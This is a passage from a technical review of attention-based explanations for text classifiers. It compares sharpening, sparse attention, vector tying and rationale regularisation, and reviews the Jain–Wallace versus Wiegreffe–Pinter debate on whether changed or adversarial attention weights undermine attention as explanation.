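| Cause | Largest weight divided by mean | Evidence in the token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder has spread the evidence | Close to 1 | Similar for nearly all tokens |
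| Task does not need attention | Close to 1 | Clearly different between tokens |
| Long text | Often well above 1 | No typical pattern |

Causes can also combine, since a classifier that finds the same evidence in every vector doesn't need attention either. Classifying a short passage from the same text helps check the role of length. If the weights grow while the spread of the raw scores stays about the same, the number of tokens was keeping the weights low. *SharpDraft* (2026), a study of faster text generation, also separates the effect of the number of tokens from that of the contrast between their scores.

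The evidence check does not carry over to a standard BERT classifier. The classifier's output layer was trained on the CLS vector, so applying it to the vectors of other tokens has no clear meaning.

If the task does not need attention, the developer can retrain the classifier with a smaller scaling factor or different starting values. If the classifier's vectors all contain the same evidence, the developer needs to change the classifier so that the evidence stays in separate places.

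### Sharpening after training

The quickest way to make a flat attention map look sharper is to raise every weight to a power and divide by the new sum. Squaring the eight nearly equal weights from the earlier example widens their range from 0.1235–0.1270 to 0.122–0.129. Raising them to the 50th power gives "the" and "but" 0.24 each and "acting" 0.06, and the resulting map would look like a confident explanation.

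Raising the weights to a power doesn't change the order of the tokens, so if noise put "the" ahead of "superb", the power exaggerates the noise. It also can't find a token that the average threshold missed. After squaring, a token passes only if its original weight exceeded the root mean square of all the weights, which is never below their mean. Higher powers can also remove useful highlights. In the peaked example, a power of 3 removes "thin" and leaves only "superb".

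Raising softmax weights to the power β has the same effect as multiplying the raw scores by β, also called lowering the temperature. This can matter if it happens inside the model, because the model then computes a different average. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6 percent of the time with 16 items, but only 53.8 percent with 1,024. Lowering the temperature whenever the entropy was high raised accuracy on 1,024 items to 57.7 percent without retraining.

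The improvement was small partly because the wrong item sometimes had the highest score, and sharper attention to a wrong item does not help. The same adjustment did not work well on a set of algorithmic tasks when applied to an already trained Gemma 2B. It clearly improved results on most of those tasks only when the model was also trained with it.

### Sharpening during training

Bujel and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training with sharper attention can change which tokens stand out. They started from Rei and Søgaard's soft attention, which gives each token its own score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and highlights tokens that score above 0.5. On the CoNLL 2010 uncertainty data, this method reached a token-level F1 of 72.42 with Rei and Søgaard's BiLSTM, but only 8.45 with RoBERTa as the encoder.

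The earlier excerpt with "may" and "seems" comes from a sentence of 36 tokens. The model gave the final full stop a score of 0.00 and every other token 0.99, in effect copying the sentence's label onto every word. These scores satisfied both of Rei and Søgaard's training penalties almost perfectly, because the penalties require only one high score and one low one in such a sentence.

The remedy was to square the scores before dividing them by their sum:

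αᵢ = sᵢ² / (s₁² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring the scores gives a token with a score of 0.3 a ninth of the weight of a token with 0.9, instead of a third. Small differences in the scores then have a larger effect on the average the classifier uses, so the model is more likely to learn to pass information through a few tokens. Bujel and colleagues, who call this method weighted soft attention, tried powers from 1 to 4 on separate data and chose 2. The table gives the averages of five training runs on a scale from 0 to 100.

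| Dataset and measure | BiLSTM, soft attention | RoBERTa, soft attention | RoBERTa, weighted soft attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (CoNLL 2010), F1 | 72.42 | 8.45 | 67.28 |
| Uncertainty, MAP | 87.82 | 20.04 | 91.18 |
| Learner errors (FCE), F1 | 28.73 | 32.16 | 33.31 |
| Learner errors (FCE), MAP | 48.56 | 48.90 | 53.91 |
| Learner errors (BEA 2019), F1 | 18.53 | 22.92 | 24.35 |
| Learner errors (BEA 2019), MAP | 31.69 | 35.79 | 41.07 |

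All of these gains must come from what the model learned while the squared weights were in use. Squaring the finished scores doesn't change their ranking, so it can't change the MAP, and the F1 is calculated from the scores before squaring. The classification of whole uncertain sentences also improved, with F1 rising from 86.25 to 87.20.

In the example sentence, "may" and "seems" kept scores of 0.99, while most other words fell below 0.1. "Not" scored 0.94, which counts as an error because the annotators had not marked it. Across the dataset, 59 percent of the highlighted tokens were correct, and the highlights covered 79 percent of the tokens the annotators had marked.

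The two collections of essays improved much less, by 1.2 and 1.4 points in F1 and about 5 in MAP. Their attention maps also stayed fairly flat. The precision of random highlighting suggests that about 15 percent of the tokens in FCE are marked as errors. Weighted soft attention found 85 percent of these errors, but only 21 percent of its highlights were correct, so it must have highlighted about 62 percent of all tokens. Ordinary soft attention highlighted about 65 percent.

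In one learner's sentence, the weighted method highlighted 20 of 35 tokens, including the misspellings "shutel" and "efect" but also most of the words around them. Grammatical errors often depend on how several words fit together, which may explain why they are harder to tie to single tokens than an expression such as "may" is.

On BEA 2019, the best single attention head of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier had a MAP of 40.55, close to the weighted method's 41.07. Choosing that head required some texts with marked tokens, which the weighted method does not need. All these figures measure plausibility, which is how well the scores match the marked tokens. A model could concentrate its evidence in the vector for "may" and still have used the rest of the sentence to build that vector.

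### Sparse attention

Sparse attention goes further than a power by giving many tokens a weight of exactly 0. The best-known version, sparsemax, replaces the exponentials of softmax with a subtraction:

αᵢ = zᵢ − τ, or 0 if that is negative

where zᵢ is the raw score, and τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. The five raw scores in the example "the food was not good" were 0.00, 0.69, 0.00, 1.79 and 2.30. If only "not" and "good" keep a positive weight, then (1.79 − τ) + (2.30 − τ) = 1, so τ is 1.545. "Not" gets 0.245, "good" gets 0.755, and the other three words get 0, since their scores are below τ. Softmax had given "not" 0.30 and "good" 0.50.

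Not every flat map becomes sparse this way. A token gets a weight of 0 only if the higher scores exceed its own by a total of at least 1. In the flat eight-token example, the raw scores differ by less than 0.03, so every token would keep a positive weight. In a text of many hundreds of tokens, differences this small could add up to 1.

Sparse attention also prevents some of the effects of length. Adding a token to a text always lowers the softmax weights of the others, but under sparsemax a new token with a low enough score leaves them unchanged. Vasylenko and colleagues proved this for the entmax family of functions, which includes sparsemax. They also found that a fixed amount of sparsity can make heads ignore too many tokens, so they let each head adjust it to the length and content of the text. After training on texts of 64 tokens, their model correctly answered 95.3 percent of the questions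 in a synthetic memory task with 65,000 tokens. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that applying softmax only to the k highest-scoring tokens also avoids dispersion, since the number of tokens that share the weight no longer grows with the text.

These results concern how well models work on long texts. Sparse attention also appeals to people who want explanations, because it seems to offer a short list of important words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) object in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that the weights apply to vectors inside the model, each of which may depend on many words. Sparse weights therefore identify a few influential vectors, but not necessarily a few influential words.

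To measure how mixed the vectors were, they used gradients to estimate how much each input word influenced each vector. For each vector, they then divided the entropy of these influences by its maximum possible value, so 0 means that the vector depended on one word and 1 means that it depended equally on all of them. They did this for BiLSTM and transformer classifiers on three datasets.

| Model and attention | Full film reviews | Baseball or hockey | Film-review sentences |
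|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Sparsemax lowered most of the values slightly, but none came near 0. Sentences in that dataset average 19 words, and at that length a value of 0.91 corresponds to about 15 words with equal influence. Even if the BiLSTM's attention selected a single vector, most of the sentence could have contributed to it.

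Meister and colleagues also varied sparsity continuously using a related function, sparsegen. As attention became sparser on the full film reviews, it correlated less with gradient-based and word-removal measures of each input word's importance. They suggest that a model pushed to use few vectors may pack more of the text into each one. They concede that those measures don't give the true importance of words either, and mention another study in which sparse attention did help with explanation.

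One of their results is hard to use. In the text, they report that the influence of the input words on the prediction became more evenly spread as sparsity increased. But the printed correlations between the sparsity setting and the entropy of that influence are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean the opposite. According to the paper, the figures show high entropy at every setting, so the main objection does not depend on the direction of this trend.

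Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reach a more favourable conclusion about sharp attention. They used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. For each dataset, they grouped the vectors with the highest attention weight in each text, then those with the second-highest, and so on. They estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's output, then compared the ranking of these estimates with the ranking of the weights.

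A rank correlation of 1 would mean that groups with more attention always contained more information. The correlation averaged 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention, and reached 0.92 for a BiLSTM with additive attention. Models with low correlations tended to have more uniform weights. When Wen and colleagues replaced softmax with Gumbel-softmax at a temperature of 0.8, which usually gives less even weights, the correlation rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models. For text classification, it did so in 59 of 63 models.

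The two studies are compatible because they examine different links between a word and the prediction. Wen and colleagues studied the link from the vectors to the output and acknowledged that they did not trace it back to the input words. Meister and colleagues found that the link between the words and the vectors was the weak one. Wen and colleagues also averaged over many texts at each rank, so a high correlation does not guarantee that the top-ranked vector is the most informative in a particular text.

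If sparse attention gives a vector zero weight in a classifier with a single attention layer before the output, we can be certain that the vector contributed nothing to the average the classifier used for its prediction. But the word at that position may still have influenced the prediction through its neighbours' vectors.

### Keeping each vector close to its word

If mixing is the problem, a more direct solution is to make the encoder keep each word's information in its own position. Tutek and Šnajder tested several ways to do this. One adds the word's original vector to the encoder's output. Another, which they call tying, adds a penalty during training that grows with the squared distance between the two:

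penalty = (δ/n) × (‖h₁ − w₁‖² + … + ‖hₙ − wₙ‖²)

Here wᵢ is the original vector of word i, hᵢ is its encoded vector, and δ now sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides some of the words and trains the encoder to predict both the hidden words and the label.

Tying made the vectors of most tokens more neutral. The probability that the average token alone gave the predicted class fell from 0.89 to 0.62 on news articles and from 0.71 to 0.59 on film-review sentences. The encoded vectors also shared more information with the original words. Classification performance fell slightly, with F1 going from 95.9 to 95.0 on the news articles and from 84.2 to 83.5 on the sentences.

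Unlike sparse attention, this method addresses the link that Meister and colleagues found to be weak. When most vectors are neutral and each is close to its own word, the choice of which ones get the weight matters more, and a highlighted word is more likely to be one the classifier used. Tutek and Šnajder still warn that the method is not foolproof. Most of their datasets had no human rationales, and they used only BiLSTM encoders. Their preliminary tests with two and three layers suggested that the benefit may shrink in deeper encoders.

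### Training attention on human rationales

Developers can also train attention to match the words that people marked. This is a form of attention regularisation, which adds a penalty to the classification error when attention differs from a chosen pattern. It should make highlights more plausible, since the penalty shrinks as attention gets closer to the marked words. Many researchers also hope that it will make the classifier rely on the right words.

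Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested that hope with a comparison that earlier studies had left out. They trained BERT and the related model DeBERTa to classify sentiment, hate speech and stance towards a topic. They regularised attention towards the human rationale in some models, and in others towards the same number of randomly chosen tokens, taken from outside the rationale where possible. Regularisation often improved classification, especially with only 100 or 200 training texts, but the random tokens often helped as much as the human rationales.

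The extra penalty probably acts as noise, which keeps the model from memorising a small training set. To test this, Herrewijnen and colleagues shuffled the labels so that memorising was the only way to learn them. Ordinary BERT began to memorise after about 100 training steps and ordinary DeBERTa after about 70, but the regularised models did not, whether their targets were human or random.

They also explained the predictions with SHAP, an attribution method that estimates how much each token contributes to the output. SHAP attributions did not agree more closely with the human rationales when attention did. Attention maps may therefore come to look more human while the classifier still uses much the same words.

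Human rationales did work better than random tokens when the training data contained a strong false clue. The researchers took 500 film reviews and changed the sentence endings in 25, 50 or 75 percent of them, using exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. They then tested the models on unmodified reviews. When 75 percent of the training reviews contained the clue, ordinary BERT had an F1 of 0.55. One form of regularisation raised this to 0.83 with human rationales, but only to 0.57 with random tokens.

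The penalty gave the same BERT model little protection when the test reviews had the punctuation the wrong way round. Its F1 was only 0.01, so it still followed the punctuation almost every time. DeBERTa did better with another form of the penalty, reaching 0.37 with human rationales and 0.20 with random tokens, compared with 0.05 without regularisation. SHAP did not reflect these improvements, so it may miss some changes in how a model decides. The lack of change in the other SHAP results is therefore weaker evidence that the decisions stayed the same.

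When an attention map is sharp because the model was trained on human rationales, it needs a separate test of faithfulness. For example, BERT regularised on full rationales could highlight "delightful" in a positive review even if it based its prediction on the exclamation marks.

Any method that sharpens attention through training also produces a different classifier. Suppose a spam filter with flat attention blocked an important message last week, and its owner retrains it with squared weights to find out why. The new filter may block the same message and highlight "free prize", but that explains at most the new filter's decision. To explain last week's decision, the owner needs the old filter and a method that does not depend on sharp attention.

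## Testing the explanation by changing the attention weights

The owner of the spam filter can test its highlights without retraining the filter. The owner keeps the token vectors and the output layer fixed, replaces the attention weights with other numbers that sum to 1, and measures how much the prediction changes. If the filter would block the message just as confidently with the weight on other tokens, the original weights were not necessary for that decision. Jain and Wallace started the dispute over attention largely with tests of this kind.

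The earlier example "the food was not good" shows how it works.

| Token | Evidence for "negative" | Original weights | "the" and "not" swapped | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| food | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| was | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| not | 4.0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| good | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total evidence | | 1.70 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
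| Probability of "negative" | | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Swapping two weights lowers the probability by 0.18, so it matters which of the two words gets the larger weight. The weights in the last column leave the prediction unchanged, but the average threshold of 0.20 would highlight "the" and "not" instead of "not" and "good".

Such alternatives nearly always exist. The five weights only have to sum to 1 and give total evidence of 1.70, so three of them are free to vary. In a film review of 179 tokens, 177 weights are free. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point about two-class classifiers, which reduce a whole text to a single number.

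It is therefore more useful to ask which tokens an alternative attention distribution can give zero weight. In the example, "good" can lose all its weight, but "not" can't, because the other words provide evidence of at most 1.0. Even if we let the probability change by 0.01, "not" needs a weight of at least 0.21, which is still above the threshold.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

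Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

They tested this on seven two-class text classification tasks, and on question answering and natural language inference. Their main model had a BiLSTM encoder, one attention layer and an output layer. For comparison, they trained models with an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so no vector contains information about neighbouring words.

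The first of the other two measures was the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The second was leave-one-out, the change in the output after removing the word. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. If the averages for a task's two classes differ, the table gives both.

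| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
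| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68 percent of word pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.08 means 54 percent, hardly better than chance, and a τ of 0.65 means about 82 percent. Agreement is much better with the averaging encoder, which suggests that the problem lies more in the BiLSTM, whose vectors mix information from many words, than in attention itself. Jain and Wallace offer the same explanation.

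They acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out don't measure the true importance of words either, and that τ counts every pair equally, so a long tail of irrelevant words can add noise. But they argue that this noise should also have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which exceeded attention's agreement with leave-one-out by more than 0.2 on average.

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) still consider τ misleading. They used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, in which the few large weights count for more, and found 0.80 between attention and gradients on full film reviews and 0.72 on the baseball and hockey messages. Their models were similar but not identical to Jain and Wallace's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, much of the disagreement that Jain and Wallace measured may concern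 words whose weights are too small to show in a highlight. Jain and Wallace don't rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the top few words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the study convincing and aimed their objections at the experiments with changed weights.

### Shuffling the weights

In the simplest of those experiments, Jain and Wallace shuffled a text's attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They measured the change by total variation distance, which for two classes is the change in the probability of either class. For many texts the change was small, even though one word had originally received a very large weight and a reader who saw it highlighted would have concluded that it decided the prediction.

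Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that one should first check whether the task needs attention at all. They trained the same BiLSTM classifier with every weight fixed at 1/n and compared the F1 scores:

| Task | Trained attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
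| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last two tasks, trained attention improved F1 by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks from their later experiments, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the film-review sentences as a borderline case. The baseball and hockey messages had also produced by far the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's classification results, so the most striking results against attention come from a task where it barely improves F1.

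However, this baseline compares two separately trained classifiers, so it shows whether a classifier could manage without attention, not whether the classifier that made a particular decision used its weights. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured both in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary models in percent, followed by the change in percentage points when the researchers altered the weights.

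| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Equal weights in training and use | Equal weights in use only | Shuffled weights in use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Full film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business or world news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Natural language inference | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |

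On full film reviews, a classifier trained with equal attention weights scored only 0.8 points lower than one trained with learned weights. Making the second classifier's weights equal after training lowered its score by 6.3 points. It therefore relied on its attention weights, although the task could be solved without them. When the aim is to explain an existing classifier's decisions, the appropriate test is to make its weights equal without retraining.

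Vashishth and colleagues conclude from the large drop in accuracy on natural language inference that attention does explain predictions about pairs of texts. But their design makes a large drop almost inevitable. The classifier receives only a weighted average of the premise's vectors, and the hypothesis affects only the weights. With equal weights, the classifier has no information about the hypothesis, and its accuracy falls to about 34 percent, close to chance for three labels. The result shows that the weights carry essential information, but not that the premise words with the largest weights are the ones that mattered.

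### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling produces only random alternatives. For each text, Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 if no token has weight in both. For "the food was not good", the divergence between the alternative and original weights is 0.36.

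For many texts, the search found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the paper's main example, the classifier gave a film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with most of the attention on "waste" in "what a waste of time". Another set of weights, which put most of the attention on "was", also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

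The diabetes task was the main exception. When the classifier predicted diabetes from a discharge summary, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search could not find very different weights with the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, so the prediction changes when those words lose their weight. For summaries without diabetes, very different weights were easy to find. This would make sense if the classifier rules out diabetes because such words are absent, since it then matters little which other words get the weight.

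To judge whether these differences were unusual, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the ordinary classifier with eight random seeds, which set its starting values. The attention weights stayed surprisingly similar for film-review sentences but varied a great deal for diabetes-negative summaries, so the differences the search found in those summaries are less impressive. The highlights are still no more reliable, because if two ordinary training runs give the same answer but highlight different words, the highlight depends partly on the random seed. When they presented the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter treated such variation as a possible sign that attention is a bad explanation.

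### Training a model to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection was that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, and had never produced a model that would compute those weights itself. They therefore trained one. Their adversary had the same design as the original classifier, and its training minimised

change in predictions − λ × difference in attention

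where λ sets how strongly the training rewards different attention. One set of learned parameters now had to produce the different weights for every text. The next table shows the adversaries with the best F1 among those whose attention differed from the original by more than 0.4 on average.

| Task | Original F1 | Adversary's F1 | Mean change in prediction | Difference in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
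| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The adversaries classified about as well as the original models. They also matched the original models' predictions almost as closely as models trained only to imitate those predictions, with λ set to 0. On full film reviews, the imitator's predictions differed from the original model's by 0.011 on average, and the adversary's by 0.014.

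Making the attention almost completely different, at a divergence of 0.69, lowered F1 to about 0.89 on full film reviews, 0.87 on anaemia and 0.64 on diabetes. With equal weights, the scores were 0.879, 0.899 and 0.706. Changing the attention this much was therefore about as harmful as removing it on film reviews, and somewhat more harmful on the medical tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that hand-made alternatives greatly exaggerate how easy attention is to manipulate. In one of their examples, a positive review praises "brilliant and moving performances". The hand-made alternative put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also accept that most of their results support the claim that attention can be manipulated. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness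 of Importance Measures in NLP*, cite Pruthi and colleagues, who also changed attention substantially without hurting performance.

### Using the weights in a simpler model

If the adversary's weights were as good an explanation as the original ones, they should point to equally useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simple network that processes each word separately and has no access to its neighbours. They imposed ready-made attention weights on this network in both training and testing, then measured its F1:

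| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On both film-review tasks, it performed much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Arbitrary weights would not have produced these results, so ordinary attention does contain information about which words are useful for the task.

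The adversary's scores on diabetes and anaemia need careful interpretation. All the adversaries in this test used a λ of 0.001, higher than in the previous table. On diabetes, the adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690 at that setting, so its weights came from a worse classifier. On anaemia, its attention was still closer to the original than on the other tasks, which Wiegreffe and Pinter give as one reason it did so well.

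The film-review results are harder to dismiss, and they support both sides. The adversary for full reviews had an F1 of 0.905 with its own BiLSTM encoder, but the simple network's F1 fell to 0.700 when it used the same attention weights. So a BiLSTM classifier can predict well while attending to words that are little use alone, presumably because its encoder has already added evidence from other words to their representations. Ordinary training seems to favour more informative weights, but the design does not guarantee them.

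The test also can't show that the BiLSTM relied on the words it weighted heavily. "Waste" is a useful clue for any sentiment classifier, so giving it a large weight would help the simple network even if the BiLSTM's prediction depended mostly on other words.

### Do weights the model would never produce count?

The classifier would probably never give "was" most of the attention in the "waste of time" review. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the attention layer is trained together with the rest of the model, so detaching its weights damages the model under study. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) likewise objects that changing the weights without retraining leaves the model in a state that matches no properly trained model. The definition in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts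 alternative weights only if the model's own attention computation could produce them. Jain and Wallace concede that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the attention layer.

Whether it matters how the new weights came about depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the claim is that the classifier rated the review negative because the weight was on "waste" and not elsewhere. Moving the weight to "was" is a fair test of this claim because it uses the vectors the classifier computed for this review. The output stays at 0.01, so the claim is false regardless of where the new weights came from.

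But the result does not make "was" an equally good explanation, since the classifier never gave it that weight. The result also does not show that the word "waste" was unimportant. The vector at "was" may be negative because "waste" occurs later in the text. Changing the weights tests only whether a particular vector was necessary for the prediction.

Madsen and colleagues object to the trained adversary for a different reason. It is a separate model with a different training objective, so it can show a weakness in the hand-made alternatives but cannot measure the faithfulness of the original. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using such a model as a counterexample assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful, because two spam filters could block exactly the same messages, one because of the phrase "free prize" and the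 other because of the code 7731. Different highlights would then be correct for each filter.

### Can several explanations be true at once?

Jain and Wallace wrote that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Some texts have more than one sufficient explanation. If a review says "superb acting and a wonderful script", putting most of the weight on either "superb" or "wonderful" could lead to the same confident prediction. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, call this causal overdetermination and say it may be harmless in text classification, because one review can contain several passages that are each enough to support the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter found a similar pattern in Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples. In one example,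 the question is where Sandra is, and the text mentions "the garden" twice, so the attention can move between two copies of the right answer.

Highlighting only "superb" would then be accurate but incomplete, and could mislead a reader into thinking that the prediction would change without that word. Jain and Wallace argue that a model should highlight all plausible explanations in such cases, though they accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

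The "was" example is different, because "was" alone is no reason to call a review negative. To tell the two situations apart, we can look at where the alternative weights fall. If they always fall on other words of praise, the text probably contains several good reasons. If they can fall on almost any word, the encoder has probably spread the evidence across the tokens. This test relies on our judgement of which words are plausible reasons, so it can suggest a cause but not confirm it.

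The weights can vary even more freely in transformers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that if a text has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights generally give exactly the same output from that head. The base version of BERT has 64 dimensions per head, so this applies from 66 tokens. At 128 tokens, the weights at each position can vary in at least 63 independent directions, but small weights limit how far they can move because no weight can be negative.

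Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output, and call the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak of attention on the separator token, which fits the earlier evidence that those weights have little effect. Effective attention can be negative, so it is awkward to display as a share. Naim and Asher offer a version that always sums to 1. It can still be negative, although they argue that it cannot. For example, if three tokens have weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and one-dimensional value vectors of 0, 1 and 2, this version gives weights of 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. A display that relies on this method should therefore check for negative weights.

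### What flat attention does to these tests

In a classifier with one attention layer, replacing the weights αᵢ with βᵢ changes the total evidence by

(β₁ − α₁)e₁ + … + (βₙ − αₙ)eₙ

where eᵢ now stands for the evidence in token i's vector. The change can be close to zero because the new weights are nearly the same as the old ones, or because all the vectors contain nearly the same evidence.

If attention is flat, shuffling the weights can't change the predicted probability much. In the earlier example of eight nearly equal weights, making them exactly equal could change the probability by at most one percentage point, so shuffling them can change it by at most two. This would be true even if "superb" were strong evidence for one class and "thin" strong evidence for the other. A null result from shuffling flat weights therefore gives no evidence about whether peaked weights matter.

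Flat attention creates the opposite problem for the search for very different weights, by making it too easy. Splitting the weight in the right proportion between one token with above-average evidence and one with below-average evidence gives the same output as equal weights. In a text of 179 tokens, putting half the weight on each of two tokens gives a distribution that differs from equal weights by 0.66, close to the maximum of 0.69. A successful search therefore shows only that the classifier could have used sharp weights instead of flat ones without changing the output.

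Jain and Wallace partly dealt with this problem by plotting their results against the largest attention weight in each text. In many texts with a large maximum, shuffling the weights still changed the output little. Very different weights that gave nearly the same output were somewhat harder to find when attention was peaked, but the trend was weak. Vashishth and colleagues obtained similar results for single texts even when the largest weight was between 0.75 and 1. Flat attention therefore cannot account for all the null results.

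The same height on two plots can mean very different things because the plots don't adjust for text length. A largest weight of 0.15 indicates almost flat attention in a text of eight tokens, but it is 279 times the mean in a discharge summary of 1,858 tokens. Dividing the largest weight by the mean would help. The median also hides cases in which a minority of the shuffles changed the prediction a lot.

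Probabilities are a poor measure of the effect of new weights when the classifier is very confident. If new weights halve the total evidence from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982, which would barely show on a plot. Recording the evidence itself, the output before the final softmax, avoids this problem.

The largest weight also doesn't show whether the vectors differ. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the vectors were by conicity, the average cosine similarity between each token's vector and the mean of all the vectors. It was between 0.43 and 0.77 for ordinary LSTM encoders on their tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. When they penalised similarity during training, conicity fell to between 0.04 and 0.24, and shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more. Accuracy on text classification fell by at most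 about 2.5 points. These results support Jain and Wallace's suspicion that many null results come from the encoder, and suggest that attention can matter more in a model whose vectors stay distinct.

### Which tests to run

Jain and Wallace showed that a BiLSTM classifier's prediction often does not depend on the particular weights in its attention map, even when one word has most of the weight. People should therefore not present a highlighted word as responsible for a prediction because of its attention weight alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that Jain and Wallace's finding holds more for some tasks than for others, and that ordinary attention weights contain real information about useful words. Neither study showed that the highlighted words in a given text are the ones the classifier relied on. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a plain-language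 account of their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against applying one verdict to every setting and ask researchers to test each one.

For a single decision by an existing classifier with one attention layer, these steps need no retraining:

1. Measure the flatness of the weights and the evidence in each token's own vector. If either is nearly the same for all tokens, shuffling will have almost no effect.
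2. Replace the weights with 1/n and record the change in the output before the softmax. If it barely changes, the attention weights did not matter to this decision and should not be shown as its reason.
3. Otherwise, shuffle the weights 100 times and look at the whole range of changes as well as the median.
4. For each highlighted token, find the smallest weight it can have while other tokens take up the rest and the prediction stays within 0.01. In the example, this is 0.21 for "not" and 0 for "good", so only the highlight on "not" passes.

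Reporting how much the weights changed is also useful. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which extends the question to models that generate text, first verifies that its intervention shifted 16 to 24 percent of the attention, then looks for changes in behaviour.

In a transformer, the closest equivalent is to change the attention weights in the last layer's CLS rows. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more of BERT's layers and found a substantial effect even on single texts. But shuffling an early layer also changes the vectors that every later layer receives. Accuracy may therefore fall because the encoder no longer works properly, so the result is not evidence that the last layer's highlights are faithful.

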